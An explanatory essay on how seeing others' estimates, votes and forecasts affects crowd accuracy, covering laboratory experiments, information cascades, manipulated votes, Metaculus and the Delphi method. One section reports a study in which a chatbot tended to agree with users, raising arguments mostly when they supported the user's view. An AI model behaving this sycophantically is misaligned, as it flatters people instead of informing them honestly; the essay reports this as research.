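Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers in the field thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. Neither humans nor AI have an advantage in forecasting AI progress itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

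Pollsters can also ask people what they want, which no forecasting system can answer for them. Most rules for improving forecasts don't apply to these answers. There is no record of accuracy to justify giving some citizens more weight or picking the best five, and extremizing would overstate the group's preference.

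## Does seeing other people's estimates make a crowd less accurate?

Seeing other people's estimates sometimes makes a crowd less accurate, but not always. Averaging works best when people's errors differ, and people who see each other's numbers tend to move closer together. In experiments where people revise their estimates after seeing others', individuals usually improve, but the group's average may improve, stay about the same or get worse. The result depends on who holds firm, how much influence any one person has and how the first guesses were spread. In all three cases, the group ends up looking more certain than it should.

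### Twelve students at a time

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 ETH Zurich students in twelve sessions of twelve. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered six factual questions, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006.

The students answered each of six questions five times. Between rounds, they saw nothing on two questions, the average of the group's latest guesses on two others, and every guess each member had made so far on the last two. The researchers varied which questions came with which information. All twelve students answered at the same time, so nobody could follow whoever went first.

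In every round, students earned 1.40 Swiss francs for a guess within 10 per cent of the truth, and less for one within 20 or 40 per cent. They earned nothing for agreeing with the group, but those who saw other people's guesses still moved towards them. The guesses bunched together, but their centre came hardly any closer to the truth.

The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range when people saw others' guesses. Lorenz and colleagues put each group's twelve guesses in order and gave the group a score of 6 if the truth lay between the sixth and seventh guesses, falling to 0 if it lay outside all twelve. Groups that saw other guesses scored about one point lower than groups that didn't. If a government's twelve advisers saw each other's estimates, they might closely agree on a wrong number.

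Finally, the students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last guesses, and their certainty rose more when they had seen the others' guesses.

Some of that confidence was justified. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance of the guesses falls and the error of their average stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Becker (2018) notes in the dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. So the exchange helped the students, who each wanted a better guess. It did little for an outsider who wanted the best average and who could no longer see how uncertain the group had been.

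### Which average suits guesses about large numbers?

Lorenz and colleagues measured each group's error using the geometric mean, which is the twelfth root of the product of the group's twelve guesses. The table, which uses the first guesses of all 144 students, shows why they didn't use the ordinary arithmetic mean.

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
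| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border, in km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Growth in Zurich's population, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders registered in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes registered, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults registered, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

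The arithmetic mean of the guesses was too high every time, and on two questions it was more than 14 times the true value. It was closer to the truth than a student's own first guess in only 21.3 per cent of cases. The geometric mean, which Lorenz and colleagues calculated by averaging the logarithms of the guesses, was closer in 77.1 per cent of cases.

The reason is that many students misjudged the order of magnitude. Suppose the true value is 200, and one person guesses 20 and another 2,000. Each is wrong by a factor of ten, in opposite directions. Their geometric mean is 200, but their arithmetic mean is 1,010 because the high guess is off by 1,800 and the low one by only 180.

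Even so, all six geometric means were 12 to 55 per cent too low, so the students shared a bias that no type of average would have removed. The choice of average also complicates the main result. Students in the average-only condition saw the arithmetic mean, because few people know the geometric one. The arithmetic mean was usually well above the truth and most guesses were below it, so seeing it moved guesses in the right direction. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the groups' error fell slightly, especially in this condition, and give this as the probable reason.

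A visible average is also easy to manipulate. A few students entered absurdly high numbers to see how far the mean would move, and the researchers had to remove those guesses. Showing everyone's estimates instead may otherwise make little difference, since Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that accuracy improved by similar amounts whether people saw all the estimates or only the average.

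### Networks with and without a central figure

A larger experiment seemed to contradict the Zurich result. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online and showed them pictures. Participants estimated quantities, such as the calories in a meal or the sweets in a jar, and percentages, such as the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone had a minute to guess and then two chances to revise. An exact answer earned $2.50, and less accurate answers earned less.

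The researchers put 1,040 of the participants into 26 networks of 40 people. In half of the networks, each person saw the average guess of the four people they were linked to. The other networks were star-shaped. One randomly chosen person saw the average guess of the other 39, who saw only that person's guess. Nobody knew the shape of their network. The remaining 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

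The table gives the average error of each group's mean, in standard deviations of the first guesses.

| Type of group | First guess | Third guess |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ties | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, when the central guess pulled the group towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, when the central guess pulled the group away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No exchange | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The networks with equal ties improved in 12 of 13 trials, and their members' average individual error fell by 23 per cent. The star networks were about as likely to get worse as to improve. The central person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth on 30 questions and away from it on 27.

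A central person could help the group without being accurate. If the true value is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central guess of 120 pulls the group in the right direction even though it is further off than the mean. An organiser could not have picked a good central person from their earlier answers, because people who were accurate on one kind of picture were hardly more accurate than others on the next. In forecasting, by contrast, most superforecasters keep their rank from one year to the next.

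Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the average. That is plausible, and the slight fall in error there is consistent with it. But the two experiments' results are also more similar than their conclusions suggest. About three quarters of the improvement in the equal networks' means came from the seven trials with percentage questions, and the mean improved in all seven. In four of the six trials with counting questions, which are closer to those in Zurich, the error of the mean changed by 0.03 standard deviations or less. The two sets of trials recruited people in different ways, so the type of question may not fully explain the difference.

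In Becker and colleagues' equal networks, too, the truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses. The spread of the guesses fell by 43 per cent, much more than the error of the mean. Measured against the spread of the guesses at the time, the truth was typically about 0.7 standard deviations from the group's mean before the exchange and about 1.1 afterwards. The group's average improved, but someone who judged its reliability by how closely its members agreed would have been misled.

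### Why do accurate people pull the average?

Becker and colleagues explain the improvement with a simple model of how people revise. Each person's new estimate is a weighted average of their old one and the average they can see:

new estimate = *α* × own estimate + (1 − *α*) × others' average

The weight *α* is 1 for someone who ignores everyone else and 0 for someone who adopts the others' average. Among participants whose revisions fitted the model, *α* averaged 0.63 at the first revision, so they relied more on their own estimates than on the others'.

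If everyone has the same number of ties and the same *α*, the guesses move closer together but their mean stays the same. If the three people who guessed 40, 60 and 80 when the truth was 94 each see the average of the other two guesses and move halfway towards it, they end up at 55, 60 and 65, and their mean is still 60. If the person who guessed 80 doesn't move, the guesses become 55, 60 and 80, and the mean rises to 65. If the person who guessed 40 doesn't move instead, the guesses become 40, 60 and 65, and the mean falls to 55.

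The group's average moves towards the people who revise their guesses least. In the experiment, these tended to be the more accurate people, with a correlation of 0.41 between the size of someone's first error and the size of their revision. This is partly because people with bad guesses are usually further from everyone else and have more room to move. Among people equally far from their neighbours' average, the correlation was still 0.25. In the equal networks, the groups where accurate people held firmest improved the most, with a correlation of −0.71 between this tendency and the change in the group's error. In the star networks there was no clear relationship, because the central person's guess had far more influence than anyone else's.

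A pollster can therefore treat resistance to influence as a sign of accuracy before the answer is known, but it is a weak sign and could easily mislead. In Becker's simulations, the group's mean gets worse if the inaccurate people are the ones who hold firm. People have little reason to be stubborn about the number of sweets in a jar. But on a question such as when machines will outperform people at every task, some who refuse to change their estimates may know more than the rest, and others may just have argued for their view in public for years.

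### When does one influential person help?

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) argue that the best network depends on the first guesses. They reanalysed four experiments, including the two above, in which 2,885 participants in 99 groups answered 54 questions.

For each question they calculated a number, *R*, that shows which of two curves better fits the first guesses. *R* is near 0 if a symmetrical bell curve fits better, and near 1 if a long-tailed curve does, with most guesses low and a few enormous. Concentrated influence made the group's mean more accurate when *R* was above 0.5 and less accurate when it was below 0.5. The guesses had long tails on most questions.

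The same exchange of estimates can make one group more accurate and another less accurate. In a small example, two groups of five people each estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. One group guesses 60, 80, 90, 110 and 660, for a mean of 200. The other guesses 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, for a mean of 100. Everyone then sees the guess of one randomly chosen member of their group and moves halfway towards it, while that member's guess stays the same. Each group's new mean is halfway between its old mean and the chosen member's guess.

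| Whose guess the group sees | New mean, long-tailed group (was 200) | New mean, even group (was 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 130 | 90 |
| Second lowest | 140 | 95 |
| Middle | 145 | 100 |
| Second highest | 155 | 105 |
| Highest | 430 | 110 |

The exchange improves the long-tailed group's mean four times out of five, because the chosen member usually isn't the one with the wildly wrong guess. It worsens the even group's mean four times out of five and never improves it.

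In the example, a central figure makes the long-tailed group more likely to improve but does not reduce its average error. The group's five possible errors after the exchange are 30, 40, 45, 55 and 330, which average 100, the same as its error before. Almaatouq and colleagues' theory is about the chance of doing better, and they note that other ways of counting errors can change which network does best. An organiser could also avoid the risk of a very large error by using the median of the group's first guesses. That median is 90, which is closer to the truth than any of the five results of the exchange.

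The reanalysis also has a weakness, because Almaatouq and colleagues treated any exchange of estimates as more centralised than none, on the grounds that some people always become more influential than others. Their test therefore mostly compares estimates made before and after an exchange, by the same or different groups, rather than star networks with equal ones. The results on the percentage questions fit their account poorly. The first guesses had no consistent skew, yet all seven equal networks that answered these questions improved. Their result is better evidence that the plain mean performs poorly when estimates have long tails than that a group needs a leader.

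### Asking the same chatbot

People can influence each other's answers without seeing them if they all consult the same source. A chatbot that thousands of poll respondents use resembles the central person in a star network, though its answers are usually better informed than those of a randomly chosen participant.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied how talking with AI affects people's answers. About 1,500 US adults each did ten of 30 tasks, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to dividing money with a stranger. Participants first recorded which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then chatted with an OpenAI model for about three minutes before deciding, and on others they decided alone.

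The chatbot tended to agree with people, raising arguments much more often if they supported the user's view. The conversations still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 per cent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected this tendency to widen it. People became more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, and more confident whether or not the task had one. The Zurich students changed in much the same way, but nobody in this experiment saw another person's answer before deciding.

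A crowd's average could become less accurate even if individual answers improve. The thousand laypeople had a typical individual error of 30, but their average had a typical error of 9.5 because the correlation between their errors was 0.1. If a chatbot cuts the typical individual error to 20 but raises the correlation to 0.5, the typical error of the average rises to 14.1. Whether real chatbots have this effect depends on how much they reduce individual errors and how much they raise the correlation, which pollsters rarely know.

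Some evidence suggests that chatbots can move a whole group in one direction. Dataconomy (2025) describes an experiment in which executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked with colleagues lowered theirs. The experiment used only one share price, so it can't show which source gives better advice, but it does show that the choice of source affected the forecasts. Chatbots can also make people's ideas more alike. Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a task in which people invented toys using a brick and a fan, and 94 per cent of the ideas from ChatGPT users had overlapping concepts.

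Using different chatbots may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good models cuts the typical error by only about 8 per cent, and averaging any number cuts it by at most 12 per cent.

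That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. On yes-or-no questions, forecasters' errors can be correlated just because the same events surprised them all. Two people who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The three models, GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini from the same period, are also well behind today's models.

Models that get a multiple-choice question wrong can choose different wrong answers, which isn't possible on a yes-or-no question, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority vote didn't always select it. Better models may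 not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

It is less clear how far these shared errors have spread to human crowds. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those the models would have given, but they were also moving towards the truth, and after adjusting for that, Spiro found no detectable effect of the models. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with forecasts from early 2023, when few people regularly asked chatbots questions. Metaculus users were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. A member of the public answering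 a poll question about AI in 2026 has more reason to ask a chatbot, and probably has easy access to one.

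## How do visible votes produce a cascade?

In the estimation experiments, everybody gave a first answer alone, but on a website that shows a running tally, only the first voter does. Everyone else sees what earlier people chose, but not why. A few early votes can then start an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own information, so later choices add no evidence.

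*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that cascades can happen even when everybody reasons perfectly and cares only about being right, so they don't require laziness or a wish to fit in.

### Four people vote on a robot

Suppose a website asks whether a new home robot will still work after a year of use, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Each visitor has one piece of private evidence, such as a friend's experience, which points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The visitors vote in turn and see all the earlier votes. If the earlier votes and a visitor's own evidence balance out, the visitor tosses a coin.

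By Bayes' rule, a visitor updates the odds on "yes" by multiplying them, for each piece of evidence, by the probability of that evidence if "yes" is right divided by its probability if "no" is right. Private evidence for "yes" therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and private evidence for "no" multiplies them by 3/7.

Ana votes first. The odds start at 1 and her evidence points to yes, so she votes yes. Everyone can work out her evidence from her vote.

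Ben votes next. If his evidence points to yes, he votes yes. If it points to no, it cancels Ana's and he tosses a coin. His yes vote is weaker evidence than hers because it may have come from the coin. If "yes" is right, he votes yes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If "no" is right, he votes yes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A yes vote from Ben therefore multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.65, or 17/13.

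Chloe sees two yes votes, but her own evidence points to no. Her odds on "yes" are

7/3 × 17/13 × 3/7 = 17/13,

which is a 57 per cent chance, so she votes yes. She would also have voted yes if her evidence had pointed that way. Dev, who votes fourth, therefore learns nothing from her vote. He is in the same position that she was in, and so is everyone after him. If a million people vote, the last 999,998 of them will vote yes whatever their own evidence.

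If Ben had voted no, his evidence would have cancelled Ana's, and Chloe would have started afresh as if she were the first voter.

### How often is the cascade wrong?

Suppose that "yes" is right. The first two people both vote yes with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both vote no with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The other 21 per cent of the time they split, and the next two people face the same chances. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore

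0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.247,

or about 25 per cent. The chance that ten people vote without starting a cascade is 0.21⁵, or 0.04 per cent.

If 101 people with the same evidence voted privately, the majority would be wrong about one time in 77,000. When votes are visible, 6 per cent of cascades are wrong even if each person's evidence is right 90 per cent of the time.

Copying still helps the people who do it. Someone far down the queue is right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for someone who votes on private evidence alone. But copying makes the total less useful to anyone who relies on it. Even after a million votes, the odds that the crowd is right are only about 3 to 1, which is between the odds from one person's evidence (2.3 to 1) and those from two people's matching evidence (5.4 to 1).

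Letting the best-informed person go first can also do harm. If Ana's evidence is right 71 per cent of the time and everybody else's 70, her vote outweighs Ben's evidence, so he copies her, and so does everyone after him. The whole queue is then right 71 per cent of the time, instead of the 75 per cent it would be if Ana's evidence were also right 70 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a queue ordered from least to best informed might do better, but would be unlikely to form by itself.

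The yes-or-no format causes much of the trouble because Ben can't show that he was undecided. If he could post a probability, Chloe would see "50 per cent" and know that his evidence pointed to no. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that when people can choose anywhere along a continuous scale, behaviour generally converges on the right choice. Visible forecasts are therefore safer than visible votes, though people can lose some of the advantage by rounding their forecasts or copying one another.

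### Why a small piece of news can break it

A crowd in a cascade looks united, but its members may hold plenty of contrary evidence that they have had no reason to use. Suppose a million people have voted yes, and a magazine then publishes a test of the robot that points to no. The magazine's tests are right only 60 per cent of the time, less often than any one voter's evidence. Even so, the next visitor whose own evidence points to no puts the chance that yes is correct at 47 per cent, and votes no. Votes depend on private evidence again, and the crowd can reverse within a few votes.

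Regular news therefore makes a wrong cascade less likely to last. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a queue of 1,000 people whose evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. Without public news, they end up in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. An average of one public report per 1,000 people raises this to 86 per cent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 per cent.

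Their possible real example is a new technology, hybrid corn. Growers in a New Mexico village began switching to it in 1945, and it yielded three times as much as their old seed. By 1947, 60 per cent had switched. Two years later only 3 per cent still grew it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. The growers may well have copied each other both in adopting the corn and in dropping it. But they also ate it, so the reversal could have come from many separate judgements.

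### Do real people reason like Chloe?

The economists Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model in a laboratory. They picked one of two urns at random. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from it, which pointed to the right urn two times in three, and then guessed aloud which urn it was. Participants earned money for correct guesses. In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses leaned far enough one way that a perfect reasoner would have followed them, and cascades formed in 41 of those rounds.

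Hung and Plott reproduced these cascades in *Information Cascades*, but other researchers doubt that participants reasoned as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than Bayes' rule did. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran a larger version with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10 per cent could make the necessary deductions.

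When most people's evidence happens to agree, their guesses look like a cascade even if no one copies. Only people whose evidence conflicts with the earlier guesses can show whether copying occurs. If many of them stick to their own evidence, real cascades start later and break more often than the model predicts, which improves the crowd's accuracy.

Frey and van de Rijt (2021) directly measured whether visible votes harm majority decisions in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. According to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-option questions on computers, such as which of two shapes was larger or when the French Revolution started. Some groups could see how many earlier people had chosen each option, and other groups couldn't.

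Individuals were more accurate when they could see the votes, as the model predicts, but majorities were less accurate. The table shows how often the majority was right, with figures from Frey and van de Rijt's appendix.

| Questions and groups | Votes hidden | Votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Most people are right alone; laboratory groups of 10–14 | 89.5% | 80% |
| Most people are wrong alone; laboratory groups of 10–14 | 35% | 57.5% |
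| Most people are wrong alone; online groups of 15 | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| Most people are wrong alone; online groups of 100 | 9% | 30% |

The first row covers 200 majority decisions in each condition. With hidden votes, 21 of them went wrong, and with visible votes 40 did.

The other rows show that visible votes can correct a crowd that shares a mistake. For example, most people who answered alone in the laboratory wrongly thought that Helen of Troy was Agamemnon's wife. If 100 people vote privately on such a question, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. If they vote in turn, a few early correct answers sometimes persuade the rest. Visible votes make the outcome depend more on luck, which helps when the private majority would have been wrong but hurts when it would have been right. The gain was clear only in the groups of 100. The laboratory gain could be chance, since it rests on only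 40 decisions per condition, and the online groups of 15 didn't improve.

Online groups of 100 usually recovered from early mistakes on easy questions, but on hard ones a wrong early majority did not tend to correct itself. People also gave the tally more weight as it grew. Among the first 50 voters, raising the share of correct earlier votes from 40 to 60 per cent increased the next person's odds of answering correctly by about 60 per cent. Among the last 50, the same change more than doubled those odds. Giving a larger tally more weight would be sensible if all the votes were independent, but in a cascade ninety votes may provide no more evidence than the first three.

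### Which songs become hits?

Visible choices also change people's preferences, though a cascade of preferences cannot be right or wrong because there is no correct answer. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

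Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned each of the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with no downloads, so the worlds were eight separate runs from the same starting point.

Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than they did among visitors who saw no download counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

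Music Lab also tested the effect of layout. In one experiment, the website showed the songs in a grid and shuffled their order for each visitor. In another, the visitors who saw download counts got a single column with the most popular song on top. Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment. Both experiments showed download counts, so a large part of the difference probably came from position on the page, although the experiments also ran separately and differed in format.

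In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran a similar market with 12,207 participants and reversed the songs' apparent popularity for some of them, so that the least downloaded songs appeared the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. This test is closer than the original to what happens when someone buys votes or runs fake accounts.

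### One false vote

A smaller manipulation can also have a lasting effect. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor added a single false vote to comments on a news site and spent five months tracking how users responded. They needed an experiment because a highly rated comment may simply be good. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got a false up-vote, 1,942 got a false down-vote and 95,290 were left alone.

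The false up-vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to up-vote the comment and raised its final score by 25 per cent on average. The false down-vote had no lasting effect on average. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that some people corrected it by voting the comment up while others added down-votes, and the two responses cancelled out. Nobody corrected the false up-votes in the same way, so a site that mainly watches for unfair criticism could miss the votes that inflate scores.

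The effect also varied by subject. According to *Meta*, a forum post that quotes the study, readers followed the false up-vote in politics, culture and society, and business, but Muchnik and colleagues couldn't detect the effect in economics, IT, fun or general news. The study averaged fewer than 600 up-voted comments per subject, so it could have missed a modest effect, and the IT result is weak evidence that people judge technology more independently.

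A study of Reddit, a large discussion site, got almost the opposite result. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) added one random vote to some of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments and checked the scores four days later.

| | Effect of a false up-vote on the final score | Effect of a false down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, Muchnik and colleagues | +25% | None on average |
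| Posts, Glenski and Weninger | +11% | −5% |
| Comments, Glenski and Weninger | No clear effect | −37% |

The most likely reason is ranking. The site Muchnik and colleagues studied did not sort comments by popularity, so a comment's score did not affect how likely readers were to see it. On Reddit, a down-vote moves a comment below other comments, and the site shows only the top 200 by default. A comment that nobody sees can't get the votes that would correct its score. The Reddit averages call for some caution because a few posts and comments got enormous scores. Statistical tests also gave different answers about whether up-votes helped comments.

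### Information, approval and position

These experiments don't separate several reasons for following a crowd. Voters may think that earlier voters know something, or may want to be seen agreeing with them. They may also choose the popular option because the site put it at the top and they never scrolled down to the others.

Secret ballots protect people who fear disapproval, but they don't stop anyone from learning from a visible tally. Hiding the tally stops that learning, but an item's position on the page still affects votes if the site sorts by popularity. Shuffling the order removes the effect of position but leaves the tally as influential as before.

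Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether people are following others for information or for approval. When people conform to avoid punishment or to fit in, each new follower makes the pattern harder to break. In a cascade, new followers add no information, so a little contrary news can reverse it.

Anonymous sites give people little reason to seek approval. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9 per cent of Reddit replies went to someone the writer had never replied to before. But The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* reports that the effect on the news site depended on whether the earlier opinion came from a friend or an enemy, so approval may have mattered there. Taylor and colleagues found little sign that false votes attracted a different type of voter. The same sorts of people voted more favourably, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.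 This doesn't show whether they wanted to be right or to agree with others.

Hung and Plott paid some participants for their own correct guesses, others when the majority was right, and others for conforming. Someone who earns money only when the majority is right has good reason to reveal private evidence, even if earlier guesses point the other way, because it may help the group. People answering an opinion poll have no such reason unless the pollster explains why separate answers are useful.

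### Do published polls move opinion?

Pollsters usually question people separately, so a poll's results can contain far more evidence than the tally in a cascade. A person who knows little about the subject may be wise to follow the poll. But if the next poll counts that person's answer as independent support, it will overstate the evidence.

Political scientists call a shift towards the side that is ahead a bandwagon effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Larry Bartels's work on American presidential nominations, in which voters reason that "25,000 solid New Hampshirites (probably) can't be too far wrong". They also cite studies in which better poll results led people to rate a candidate more warmly, even after the researchers allowed for other influences. Such studies can't entirely rule out that the same event, such as a good debate, improved both the poll results and the ratings.

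Evidence from France avoids that problem. Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had already revealed the winner. *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compared elections before and after a change in the law ended this. Knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points, and the people who still voted were more likely to choose the winner. Some of the winner's gain may have come from losing candidates' supporters staying home rather than from voters changing their minds.

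Elections give people motives that a poll on technology doesn't, such as backing a winner or not wasting a vote. But people have more reason to learn from others when they know little about a subject, and most people know less about AI than about a presidential candidate. The French study can't show which of these differences matters more.

### What happens when platforms hide the tally?

The most direct remedy is to show the tally only to people who have already voted. Frey and van de Rijt's experiment tested something similar, with groups that never saw the votes. On questions that most people get right, hiding the votes raised the share of correct majorities from 80 to 89.5 per cent, but individuals lost the help of earlier answers. A site can restore some of that help by letting people revise their answers after a private first vote. Frey and van de Rijt cite experiments in which this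 made crowds more accurate than private votes alone. The site should also keep the first votes, because it can treat only those as separate evidence.

Evidence from working websites is weaker. Glenski and Weninger describe a comparison by Wu and Huberman of two rating platforms, one that showed earlier ratings and one that hid them until the user had voted. Opinions followed regular patterns when ratings were hidden, but tended to end up neutral or form a polarized consensus when they were visible. The platforms may have attracted different users, though, so hiding the ratings may not have caused the difference.

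Random ordering has a clearer drawback. Glenski and Weninger also describe an experiment in which Lerman and Hogg asked people to read and rate posts in various orders. A random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people many dull posts, so they engaged less. Sorting by popularity gave inconsistent results because small early differences grew. A poll can easily shuffle six options, but a site with thousands of comments can't expect readers to look through a random selection.

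The forecasting site Metaculus instead delays showing its community forecast, which is the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. An update hid this figure until ten different people had forecast. Previously, a single user could reveal it by making ten forecasts.

The robot example gives a rough idea of what such a delay could achieve. If the first ten people vote without seeing a tally, the majority is right 85 per cent of the time and wrong 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise they tie and the process starts afresh. This cuts the share of wrong cascades from 25 per cent to about 7. The ten lose little accuracy, at most 5 percentage points each. Metaculus users give probabilities, which reveal more than votes, so the site's risk of a wrong cascade without a delay was probably lower than 25 per cent.

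Nobody seems to have measured the delay's effect in practice. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found little evidence of herding on Metaculus, and none that it grew with the number of forecasters. However, users picked the existing median unusually often, even after the analysis adjusted for their preference for multiples of five. The analysis didn't compare questions with and without a hidden period, so the delay may have limited herding, or users may not have copied much anyway.

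Hiding the forecast only for people who ask is a weaker measure than hiding it by default. In the LessWrong discussion *Why do Metaculus and Manifold display the community*, one forecaster wanted the default changed to avoid being anchored by the figure. Another replied that Metaculus already offered the option to hide it, but only to users above a certain level. The people most likely to use that option already worry about copying, while newcomers, who have the most reason to copy, see the forecast before making their own.

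Metaculus has also hidden the crowd median for longer on many questions in its Quarterly Cup tournament, to identify and reward exceptional forecasters. Anyone can match the crowd by copying a visible median, so only forecasts made before people saw it can show who is skilled.

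## Does the Delphi method make group judgements more accurate?

The Delphi method usually makes a group's estimate slightly more accurate than a plain average of its members' first answers. People answer a questionnaire privately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. A website that hides its tally until everyone has voted, and then lets them revise, works in much the same way. The method does badly on questions that many people answer confidently and wrongly. Researchers now use it to estimate AI risk, but they have no outcomes to score it against.

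### How the method works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), they wrote that its purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Dalkey came to think the name misleading, because little about the procedure was oracular.

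Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, describes three features of the method. Answers are anonymous, so nobody can dominate the group by talking the most. The organiser controls the feedback, so people see a summary of the previous round instead of a long discussion full of irrelevant remarks. The group's final answer is a statistic, usually the median of the last round, so every answer counts and people don't have to agree.

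*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. The organiser reports the middle half of the group's answers, and anyone whose answer falls outside that range must defend or reconsider it.

Suppose nine specialists forecast the percentage of households that will own a home robot in ten years, and the figure turns out to be 40. After the first round, the organiser reports that the median forecast is 25 and the middle half of the forecasts runs from 15 to 40. Of the four people outside that range, three move their forecasts closer to the median. The fourth, who said 60, explains that a large landlord plans to put robots in its flats, and the organiser passes this on anonymously.

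| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The nine answers, person by person | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 35, 40, 60, 90 | 15, 20, 15, 30, 30, 35, 40, 60, 50 |
| Median | 25 | 30 |
| Mean | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| Gap between lowest and highest | 85 | 45 |

The median's error falls from 15 points to 10, while the mean becomes slightly less accurate. The gap between the lowest and highest answers nearly halves, so the group looks much more certain than its small gain in accuracy justifies.

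The median rises because the landlord's plan persuades the people who said 20 and 25 to raise their estimates to 30. If only the three people at the extremes had moved, the median would have stayed at 25, because moving towards a median can't change it unless somebody crosses it.

### What controlled studies found

In 1968, Dalkey's team tested the method by asking students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between the first and second rounds, the group's median improved on 89 questions, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80. In each of the 11 groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse. The typical improvement was small, partly because many first-round medians were already close to the truth.

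Groups did not become more accurate by answering again without feedback. In two experiments, groups answered the same 20 questions a second time, and their medians improved 13 times and got worse 16 times. When the groups then saw the feedback figures and answered a third time, their medians improved 15 times and got worse 11 times. All of that net gain came from one experiment, so it is weak evidence that the feedback caused the improvement.

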